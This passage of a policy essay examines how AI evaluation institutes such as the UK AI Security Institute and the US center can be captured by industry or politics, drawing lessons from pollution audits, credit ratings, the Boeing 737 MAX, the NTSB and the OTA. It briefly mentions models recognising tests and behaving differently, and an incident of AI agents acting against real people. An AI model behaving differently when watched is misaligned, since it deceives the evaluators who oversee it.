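Critics of the White House arrangement told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the center's findings out of deference to the technology industry. A company that wanted a result hidden would then need to persuade a political adviser rather than the testers. An evaluator close to government is also more useful to politicians when its findings suit them. Burnham asked AISI to publish its November warning letter, but a prime minister who wanted to reassure voters could have withheld it.

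A draft bill of June 2026 from the House Science Committee Republicans (2026) would make the American center harder to abolish by requiring the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. But this requirement alone would not have kept Burns in his post or prevented the pause in publication. To do that, the law would also have to limit the reasons for removing a director or withholding a report.

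### When Washington kept models from London

A government can also interfere with another country's evaluator. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

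A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and added, "Because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the White House was then weighing the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models. If a new model can find weaknesses in American networks, it makes some sense to repair them before more people get access to the model.

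But AISI's testers also look for weaknesses that developers can fix before release, so delaying their work also harms security. Both aims can be met if American reviewers start early. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the beginning of September. The official said it was policy for the US to review every frontier model first. If that policy was followed for Astra, both countries had time to test it.

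Anthropic appears to have complied. It had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model. Kelly linked the request to three models the companies launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Once a model was public, AISI could test it as an ordinary customer, but too late to find faults before release.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters summary, American developers could again give Britain early access without trouble from the administration. Neither the White House nor the companies responded to Reuters, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between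 the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the Politico report.

Because AISI depends on companies, it also depends on the American government. Better relations with OpenAI would not have helped, since the American government was asking the company to withhold access. A British law could have given AISI a right to the models, but American companies would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

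The episode also weakens a possible safeguard against political control. When the American center stopped publishing, AISI could still inform Americans about American models, and on 28 September it published a critical report on GPT-6 Astra. It could do so because it already had the results. A longer interruption would have left it with less to report about newer models.

### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

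The British government renamed AISI from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, less than four months before the American renaming. It also announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, responded the same month. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence, such as an adversary extracting sensitive data from a model trained on it. But she warned against superficial checks that would give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships.

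Her concern combines the two kinds of influence. Once a defence ministry has decided to use a company's model, both the ministry and the company want to hear that the model is safe. AISI works for the government, which in that case is also a customer with a deadline.

AISI's later work does not support the broadest version of this worry. The institute continued to study alignment and published unfavourable results about OpenAI's most important model. However, those results described how models behave in simulations, which is more embarrassing for a company than for a minister. A harder test of AISI's independence would be whether it would report that a system already used by the British armed forces is unsafe. Such a report might be classified for good reasons, in which case the public could not tell whether AISI had written it.

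### Giving staff a way to report interference

Health agencies have more experience with this problem. GAO reported in April 2022 that staff at three American agencies had seen what they thought might be political interference in the Covid response. It recommended that the agencies set up procedures for reporting and handling such allegations, and train staff to use them.

For its 2023 study, GAO asked 11 experts to discuss six cases that both parties had identified as significant. In one, political appointees allegedly tried to edit the weekly scientific report of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The health department told GAO that it was revising its rules to ban political interference and to explain how staff could report it. It had also appointed an interim official to protect scientific integrity.

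GAO did not assess how well these safeguards work, but its approach would fit an AI evaluator fairly easily. If a deputy director told a tester to delete a result because the minister was about to announce a contract with the company, the tester could take both drafts to an integrity official who does not answer to the deputy director. That official could ask for a scientific reason for the deletion. The official would need security clearance, or the deputy director could end the inquiry by calling the result classified.

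A reporting procedure works best against quiet pressure on a particular result. It would have done little about the June pause, which people could discover without an internal complaint. Senior officials imposed the pause on all model reports and defended it on security grounds. Congress could have passed a law overruling the administration, but its members had only written letters, and the center had not resumed publication by November.

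### What secrecy does to findings

Secrecy can also encourage regulatory capture, even if the government has no wish to help the company. In the earlier calculation, reporting was worth more than silence because an outside reviewer had a one-in-four chance of discovering a concealed finding. Suppose the government classifies the evaluator's work and that chance falls to one in twenty. The review then adds only £60,000 to the value of reporting, bringing it to £360,000, which is less than the £500,000 value of silence.

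Secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. If poor prompts lead an evaluator to wrongly conclude that a model is harmless, another laboratory could notice the error in a published report but not in a classified one. People who suspect political interference may also distrust accurate findings. In a September 2020 poll cited by GAO, about four in ten American adults thought that two leading health agencies paid too much attention to politics when handling Covid treatments and guidance.

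Secrecy has a mixed effect on academic abstraction. A secret report can be very useful if it reaches the right person, and it can include details that a public one must leave out. An NSA engineer who learns exactly how a model broke into a network can repair similar networks. But a hospital choosing software, a state regulator or a small power company without security clearance gets nothing from the same report. An evaluator's work is also more easily wasted when only a few officials can read it, because nobody else can act on a finding they ignore.

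## Does avoiding one failure cause the other?

Capture seems to come from being too close to AI companies, and abstraction from being too far away from anyone who builds or uses AI. This suggests a dilemma:

1. An evaluator needs a close relationship with companies to get the information that makes its tests useful.
2. A close relationship leads to capture.
3. An evaluator that keeps its distance avoids capture, but loses information and relevance.
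4. Every evaluator must therefore accept more of one failure to have less of the other.

Araujo and colleagues describe a milder version of the dilemma, in which safety institutes must work closely with industry and still be ready to hold it accountable. They say that governments everywhere struggle with this balance. The full dilemma implies that reformers can only choose which failure they mind less. Each of its premises is partly true, but none is strong enough to support that conclusion.

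### What closeness provides

A close relationship with a company can mean access to its models or good relations with the people who built them. A law can compel the company to hand over a model with its safeguards switched off, but it can't make an engineer volunteer that her team rushed one of those safeguards. How much an evaluator loses by keeping its distance therefore depends on the test. Running a model against a simulated company network requires access but little conversation, while finding the weak points in a company's monitoring is much easier with help from the people who run it.

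Even complete access may not give an evaluator the information they want. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that a model can still recognise a test and behave differently when the evaluator can see its training logs and weights (the numbers that determine what it does). The evaluator then needs better methods, which a friendlier company may not have either.

Treating information as something that companies own and evaluators collect raises a deeper problem. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg (2018), in *Beyond regulatory capture*, argue that most studies of capture wrongly assume that expertise forms outside politics and can therefore be neutral. In their view, people with different values and ways of knowing create expertise together, partly through the political process. Their example is the cybersecurity standards for the American power grid. According to *Regulating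 Cybersecurity*, industry, rather than federal regulators, has the central role in designing and enforcing these standards, which critics have called incomplete or even irreparably flawed.

AI evaluation fits this description well. In 2023, no company had a finished science of dangerous capabilities for AISI to copy. Companies and institutes are still working out what counts as uplift and how closely a proxy model must resemble the released one. If an evaluator stays out of that work, companies will settle more of these questions without it.

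Evaluation bodies therefore have good reason to work closely with companies, because they produce expertise together, but this also makes capture harder to identify. Carpenter and Moss's standard is difficult to apply if companies helped define a dangerous result, because anyone alleging capture would be using a measure that the companies had already influenced.

### Does closeness lead to capture?

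The best evidence that avoiding one failure might cause the other comes from a study of 96 Australian regulators, which Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) discuss in *Responsive Regulation*. The regulators were more likely to cooperate with companies than to prosecute them when they oversaw few companies, when they oversaw a single industry, when the same inspectors regularly dealt with the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Frontier AI testing meets the first two conditions almost perfectly, and AISI has recruited from the companies it tests.

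These findings could mean that the regulators were captured, but they could equally mean that cooperation was working. Ayres and Braithwaite use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why. In this game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Cooperation can last if the players expect to meet again, because a player who cheats can expect retaliation. But repeated meetings also let an official and a company learn whether they can trust each other with a corrupt bargain. The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors, but this also prevents the familiarity that honest cooperation needs.

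This is the most convincing form of the dilemma, but it shows only that closeness creates an opportunity for capture. A low rate of prosecution doesn't show whether officials took it. Reiss (2012) argues that researchers should stop "name calling" and find out when a close relationship serves the public, which is "an empirical question". Research on the revolving door supports this approach, since the prospect of an industry job seems to have made patent examiners more lenient and SEC lawyers tougher.

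Ayres and Braithwaite even argue that some capture is desirable. In their original article, *Tripartism* (1991), a captured agency gives some weight, α, to the company's payoff and the rest, 1 − α, to its own. In an example with invented payoffs, the company can cheat by hiding a fault, and the evaluator can cheat by publishing a sensational report without giving the company time to fix the fault. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

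If the company cooperates, the evaluator gains 1 by publishing the sensational report and costs the company 4. It will do this only if

(1 − α) × 1 > α × 4, so α < 0.2

If the company hides a fault, the evaluator gains 2 by retaliating and costs the company 3. It will retaliate only if

(1 − α) × 2 > α × 3, so α < 0.4

An evaluator whose sympathy for a company (α) is between 0.2 and 0.4 treats an honest company fairly and still punishes a dishonest one. Above 0.4 it forgives everything, which is what people usually fear from capture. This range disappears under some other payoffs, and nobody can measure α in a real institute. Still, the example shows that some sympathy can improve an evaluator's behaviour, so harm need not rise with closeness.

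### Distance does not prevent capture

Scientists can work far from a company's products and still do the research that the company prefers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how American tobacco companies arranged this through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and preferred basic cancer research, which threatened the companies less.

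Much of this research was good science, but the tobacco industry had steered it, and it did little to help anyone decide what to do about cigarettes. Capture and abstraction therefore occurred together. The same could happen to an AI evaluator. A company might willingly supply data for a study of how persuasive language models are in general, because the study wouldn't name any product or delay a launch.

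Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding of universities has similar effects, but their evidence is weaker. They looked at computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58 percent) had received money directly from a large technology company at some point. The figure was also 58 percent for all professors working on AI, so companies do not seem to have favoured those who wrote about ethics. A past grant also does not show that anyone changed a research question.

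They acknowledge several of these limits. They say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence research, whereas litigation exposed the tobacco companies' motives. They also accept that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to trace than deaths from smoking. They chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", but the comparison turned some readers against the paper itself. Williams (2021) reports in *The paper has been very divisive* that academics at one conference rejected it as "conspiratorial". The complaint is fair about the comparison's tone, but a funder can still distort a field by choosing among honest projects, without conspiring with anyone.

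Research on social media provides more direct evidence. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the research in top journals had ties to industry through funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties went undisclosed. Research with ties tended to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features. Companies may have caused this difference, or chosen to work with scientists who already preferred other topics. Either way, policymakers would get a skewed picture, because the industry-linked research also attracted more of their attention.

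Distance from companies also isn't the usual cause of irrelevant research. The official who waited 18 months for the Alan Turing Institute's Covid analysis needed a team closer to government. An AI evaluator could keep its distance from companies and still talk every week to the hospital regulators who use its findings.

### Connected and independent

*Embedded Autonomy* (Evans, 1995) gives a good reason to treat closeness to industry and independence from it as separate qualities, not opposite ends of one scale as the dilemma implies. Evans compared how Brazil, India and South Korea built up their computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s, and concluded that effective states combined two qualities. Their agencies recruited on merit and offered long careers, which made officials loyal to the agency and its goals. The agencies also had dense ties to industry, through which they constantly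 negotiated policy. Evans called this combination "embedded autonomy" and found that Korea came closest to it. An agency with loyal officials but no industry ties lacks information, and one with ties but no such loyalty can't act independently of the interests of the companies it deals with.

The table places real bodies in the four possible combinations. Two of them are not evaluation bodies, but they illustrate the combinations well.

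| Informative ties to industry | Able to act against it | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Largely | UK AI Security Institute | It tests unreleased models and published damaging results about GPT-6 Astra, but companies can withdraw access |
| Strong | Doubtful | US CAISSI | It sees models early, but it is also industry's main contact in government, and officials halted its public reports on models |
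| Weak | Yes | Ada Lovelace Institute | It criticises companies and governments freely but has no special access to unreleased models |
| Weak | No | University scientists on tobacco council grants | They depended on industry money and studied questions far from the product |

The EU AI Office's legal powers would place it alongside AISI or above it, but we can't tell from those powers alone how well its staff know the companies. The American government has shaped CAISI's position as much as industry has.

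Evans's cases are encouraging, but they differ from AI evaluation in two ways. His successful agencies mainly promoted an industry, which he expected to work better than policing one, whereas an evaluator has to find fault. Korea's agencies also started with an unusual advantage, because colonial rule and war had left private companies very weak. As those companies grew, the state lost influence over them, and by 1986 top civil servants earned less than half as much as senior managers in large firms. AI evaluators start out facing companies that are already rich and powerful.

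The Australian study is a closer parallel. It identified a group of regulators, including those for banks, oil rigs and medicines, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them and stayed on cooperative terms with industry. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that the threat of severe penalties makes cooperation easier, although the study could not measure whether these regulators achieved their goals. It does at least show that an agency can cooperate with companies while keeping the power to penalize them severely.

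### What each combination is worth

A simple model helps to compare them. Let I be the share of the important information that an evaluator obtains, C its candour in reporting what it finds, and U the uptake of its findings, each from 0 to 1. Its public value is

V = I × C × U

The factors are multiplied because a zero for any of them makes the others useless. The figures below are invented.

| Evaluator | I | C | U | V |
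|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on companies | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Detached | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Legal right of access | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

The detached evaluator is nearly twice as candid as the dependent one but worth little more than a third as much, because it knows less and fewer people use its work. It would gain almost nothing from more candour, but raising its information from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase its value by a third. The dependent evaluator has the most to gain from candour. The evaluator with legal access does better than both, which would be impossible if closeness and independence were opposite ends of a single scale. However, its lead only illustrates what a law might achieve.

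The model's most important omission is that candour today can reduce access tomorrow. Suppose the dependent evaluator raises its candour from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises its value that year from 0.24 to 0.43. If the company then permanently cuts the evaluator's information to 0.3, the evaluator's value falls to 0.16 in every later year. Its total value over three years is still slightly higher than if it had kept its candour at 0.5 (0.76 against 0.72), but over four years it is lower (0.92 against 0.96). A director who cares about the public could therefore decide in good faith to soften a report.

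That reasoning depends on how likely the company is to retaliate. With these figures, candour is better in the long run unless the chance of retaliation is above about 71 percent. OpenAI kept working with AISI after the critical Astra report, so a director who assumes retaliation is certain may be giving up candour unnecessarily. A legal right of access would help mainly by lowering the risk of retaliation.

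The model also leaves out the harm that concealing a finding may do. People who hear nothing alarming from a government tester may trust a dangerous AI model more than they would have if nobody had tested it. A half-candid evaluator could then be worse than none, and the detached one would look much better by comparison.

### Bringing in a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite's own solution to the dilemma is tripartism, which lets the regulator stay close to companies while a third party watches both. A public interest group gets all the information the regulator has, joins the regulator's negotiations with a company, and has the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. In a factory, for example, an elected union representative would accompany the safety inspector, attend the meeting after the inspection and receive the report. If the inspector failed to act on a dangerous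 machine, the representative could take the company to court herself.

Companies could try to capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making its position contestable, so that rivals can see what it agreed to and replace it. The threat that another group will step in can be enough. An Australian consumer federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time, but it sometimes asked other committees for drafts and minutes. The standards body warned the federation about issues that affected consumers, because it knew the federation would probably find out anyway and cause trouble.

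The two men call their case "purely theoretical", but Evans gives a similar real example. In the Indian state of Kerala, the government had close ties to organised workers and peasants, who protested when public services failed. If a local health centre had no staff for a few days, people demonstrated outside the regional government office. This pressure helped Kerala achieve unusually good health and literacy for such a poor place.

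Critics doubt that the idea works as well elsewhere. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. *Empowering Stakeholders* holds that collaborative regulation needs, at a minimum, local issues, groups willing to cooperate and a way to exclude fringe groups that want to subvert the process. Frontier AI is a global issue, and interested groups disagree about which risks are real. Whoever decided which groups were fringe would have a lot of power.

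An AI evaluator could still adopt part of the scheme. The third party could be a customer rather than a charity, since Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms might defend the public's interest in reliable cars. Hospitals, banks and power companies have a similar interest in knowing the faults of the models they buy. Their representatives could see draft reports and ask why the evaluator had dropped a test from its plan. They would need money for technical advisers. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that tripartism fails when the weaker party has no power or information of its own.

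Secrecy is the hardest obstacle. A representative with security clearance could read a report on how a model helps make a nerve agent, but she couldn't tell the people she represents what was in it. They couldn't judge whether she had challenged the evaluator or gone along with it, so they would have no good reason to replace her.

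## What do older testing and inspection regimes show?

The oldest AI evaluation bodies are three years old, so there is little direct evidence about which arrangements keep them honest and useful. Factory inspection, bond rating and aircraft certification have much longer histories, which include one large randomised experiment and several instructive failures.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the factory in each of three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its auditor.

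That system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed scientific qualifications, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

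Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied 473 factories around the state's two largest cities. They placed 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
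2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the two readings of each pollutant:

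error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

Suppose an auditor reports 140 units of a pollutant, the college finds 200, and the standard deviation is 100. The error is −0.6, negative because the auditor reported too little. The researchers averaged these errors across nine pollutants, then paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

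Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. The table gives the results for particulates, a form of air pollution. "Just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

| Particulate readings just under the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
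| Found by the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the particulate limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors were making up figures low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported that a factory was within the limit in about 29 percent of readings. The new rules cut that share to roughly 5 percent.

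Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the factories under the new ones. So the possibility that better auditors chose to work under the new rules doesn't explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. This estimate is much less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to 0.14 or 0.11.

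Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a factory slightly exceeded the limit, but in more than 70 percent when pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where factories could expect the regulator to act on them.

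The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all four. Accuracy pay may have mattered, since reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, at the start of the second year, with no such jump under the old rules. But the researchers did not randomise that change separately.

They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who gets higher pay without checks can keep the money or return some of it to the factory. Checks help less if factories can still choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. A reformer who copied only one of the changes should therefore not expect false reports to fall by 80 percent.

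The state regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's national rules of August 2025 also require it, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility. The gains could also fade, since the experiment lasted only two years and the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

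The experiment is good evidence that the same inspectors report more honestly when the company they inspect has less power over them. AISI's public funding already resembles the experiment's central fund. But a company that can withhold its next model from AISI has much the same power as a factory that can dismiss its auditor. The experiment therefore supports guaranteeing evaluators access to models at least as much as it supports assigning AI auditors centrally.

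### Credit ratings and who pays for them

Until 1970, the two main American credit rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's then began charging the issuers, the organisations that borrow by selling bonds. Jiang and colleagues note that S&P kept charging investors until 1974, when it also switched to charging issuers.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P rated the bonds lower than Moody's did. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest because they promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. A general change in the economy is unlikely to produce that pattern.

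Higher credit ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. An issuer may share more information with a rating agency it pays, and there is some evidence that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults. Voluntary access in AI may involve the same trade-off between leniency and information.

Having investors pay for credit ratings also creates a conflict of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond wants it to be rated highly. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found preliminary evidence that this biases ratings, though less so when the rated company's investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise them. A publicly funded AI evaluator is in a similar position, since it depends less on companies but more on ministers.

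The way S&P's ratings rose also fits the earlier condition for when silence is worthwhile, kS > R. The agency was more generous where it had more to gain, so its average behaviour would have been a poor guide to how it handled its most lucrative cases. Comparing AISI's verdicts with those of an evaluator that needed nothing from the company could help show whether the same pattern exists there, much as the study compared S&P with Moody's.

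### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety in the United States, let a manufacturer's own employees do much of the inspecting, which went further than letting companies pay their inspectors. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

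The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it delegate. Under a program it established in 2005, a manufacturer's employees carry out tests and inspections on the FAA's behalf. The FAA reviews their work and decides whether to issue a certificate. The agency was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and remain directly involved in new or safety-critical ones. For the Boeing 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91 to Boeing.

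After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed the crashes partly on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. Several findings support that charge:

- In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 percent of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure".
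- Some of these employees did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to.
- Senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on another airliner, the 787.
- In a 2020 survey, 56 percent of the FAA's aircraft certification staff said that outside influence on the agency was excessive and was affecting safety.

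According to Business Jet Traveler, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA raised concerns about a design inside the company in 2016. The employee did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the managers' decisions are better evidence of capture than the rising number of delegated tasks. The FAA's experts had made a technical judgment about safety, and their superiors chose the option that suited Boeing. More delegation could mean that the agency was short of staff.

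The investigation has limits as evidence. Democratic staff wrote the report, and they also blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and management. The FAA had delegated work to industry for more than 50 years, and in many instances during the program, company employees did more than 90 percent of the certification work. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Delegation can coexist with an excellent safety record, although the committee thought this record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

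AI companies face less outside control than Boeing did, since neither Britain nor the United States requires a certificate before a frontier model is released. A government evaluator also sees only part of a company's testing. If it relies on the company for the rest, it can miss a danger that the company's staff have already found. Hiring more government testers would only partly solve this, because the missing information may be in an internal message that nobody had a duty to share with the evaluator.

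### An investigator without regulatory powers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents. It is separate from the aviation regulator, the FAA, so it can criticise both the manufacturer and the regulator. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in Boston in 2013, it concluded that Boeing had not considered the most severe effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had failed to spot the omission, which the FAA would have found harder to conclude about itself.

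The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and evidence under *Chapter 11* of the federal transport code, but it cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. It has to persuade regulators and companies to act, partly by publishing a "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements, according to GAO. It monitors each recommendation until it can close the case, which usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

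Recipients eventually implement most NTSB recommendations. AIN's *NTSB* (2007) reports that the board had issued more than 12,100 since 1967 and that 82 percent had been implemented. Arnolt Center's more recent *Up in the Air* is less favorable. Of the 1,396 aviation recommendations that the NTSB has sent to the FAA since 2000, the board closed nearly 25 percent as "unacceptable action" or replaced them with new ones after another crash.

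These figures are compatible because the older one covers every kind of transport and every recipient. The FAA did not necessarily adopt the other 75 percent in the newer count, because some recommendations may still be open, and NTSB's *Status Explanation* has a separate category for those that events have overtaken.

Even 82 percent is hard to interpret, because some recipients would have made the change anyway and an investigator can improve its score by recommending easy changes. Still, the NTSB's record is good evidence that a body can have considerable influence without regulatory powers.

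Like the NTSB, AISI lacks regulatory powers, but it also lacks the NTSB's subpoena power. The NTSB usually makes recommendations after an accident, when the harm is undeniable and the public wants action, and a law couldn't give an AI evaluator that advantage. AISI mostly warns about harm that has not happened, and it may be asking a company to delay a valuable product. The incident in August 2026, when AI agents acted against real people, was more like an NTSB case, except that AISI was reporting on its own test.

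### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that it would not have to rely on the executive branch for technical advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. The office generally set out policy options without recommending one. By 1995 it had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

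*Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995), a New York Times article published days before the office closed, described it as "widely praised" for its impartial advice. But many people complained that the advice came too late. An assessment could take 18 months or more, partly because of thorough peer review. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. In 1979 Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, passed on colleagues' complaints that most of the studies gathered dust in a warehouse.

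A 1995 article in The Scientist observed that the office's reports "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact. That may understate the office's influence, since a report can improve a debate without changing a vote. But it suggests the office would have struggled to prove its worth to a sceptical legislator.

In 1995, a new Republican majority that had pledged to cut congressional staff ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment. The timing suggests that academic abstraction alone doesn't explain the decision. Legislators had complained about the office's usefulness since at least 1979, but its budget had grown since then.

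Some Republicans had also distrusted the office since the 1980s, when it published a critical assessment of President Reagan's missile defence plan. Senator Jesse Helms called its work "both pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later replied that the office had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. An evenly divided board could not settle that argument, because the two sides disagreed about whether the finding was biased.

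Partisanship only partly explains the office's abolition and the failure to revive it. Ron Packard, the Republican who led the case for abolition in the House, praised the office's "invaluable service" and argued that other agencies could do the same work. Two other Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, tried and failed to move most of its staff to the Congressional Research Service and cut its budget by about a third. Democrats controlled both chambers from 2007 to 2010 but did not bring the office back. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive it, but the final budget included no money for it.

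Packard's argument about duplication looks weak in hindsight. The Government Accountability Office, one of the agencies that were supposed to take over the work, produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Harvard Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) still finds a need for both agencies. It recommends reviving the OTA with updated procedures and expanding the GAO's own team.

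Partisanship and the promise to cut staff are probably the main reasons the office closed in 1995. Its irrelevance helps explain why it had too few defenders and why later majorities managed without it. A committee chair of either party who needed its advice every month would have had more reason to fight for it.

AISI works much faster than the OTA did, and it has the prime minister's attention. But it could lose that attention after an election, and the OTA's history suggests that a reputation for neutrality would not make up for the loss. An evaluator would be safer if opposition politicians and officials outside its department also depended on its findings.

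### What is different about AI

Random assignment worked in Gujarat with hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms. Only a few companies make frontier models, and very few testers have access to classified knowledge, which leaves little to assign at random. Frequent reassignment would also waste time, because testers have to learn how each company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where that learning takes a lot of work. They add that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, but that recent American experience shows this isn't enough to keep reports reliable.

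The small number of companies also makes it harder to find out what works, and there may never be an AI experiment as convincing as the one in Gujarat. A government could put two AI companies under one set of rules and two under another, but any difference in the results might reflect differences between the companies.

AI models also change much faster than the products in the older cases. An airliner can stay in service for decades, so a safety recommendation that takes five years to implement may still save many lives. Within three months of GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI had published tests of its successor. AI models are easier to retest, though, because a company can keep an exact copy that a second team could test, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day.

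The second team would still need to agree with the first about what to measure. Gujarat's particulate limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and colleges used the same equipment and procedures, so a consistent gap between their readings was good evidence of false reporting. If two AI evaluators disagree about how much a model would help someone make a weapon, one may be too lenient, or they may have asked different questions. Paying testers to agree could reward them for making the same mistake.

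In other industries, later events often reveal a bad judgment. When borrowers default or aircraft crash, investigators can check what the rating agency or regulator had concluded. An AI evaluator may warn of a danger that never materialises, perhaps because the company fixed the fault or because the warning was wrong. There have been few real AI disasters to learn from, so careful evaluators are harder to distinguish from alarmist or complacent ones.

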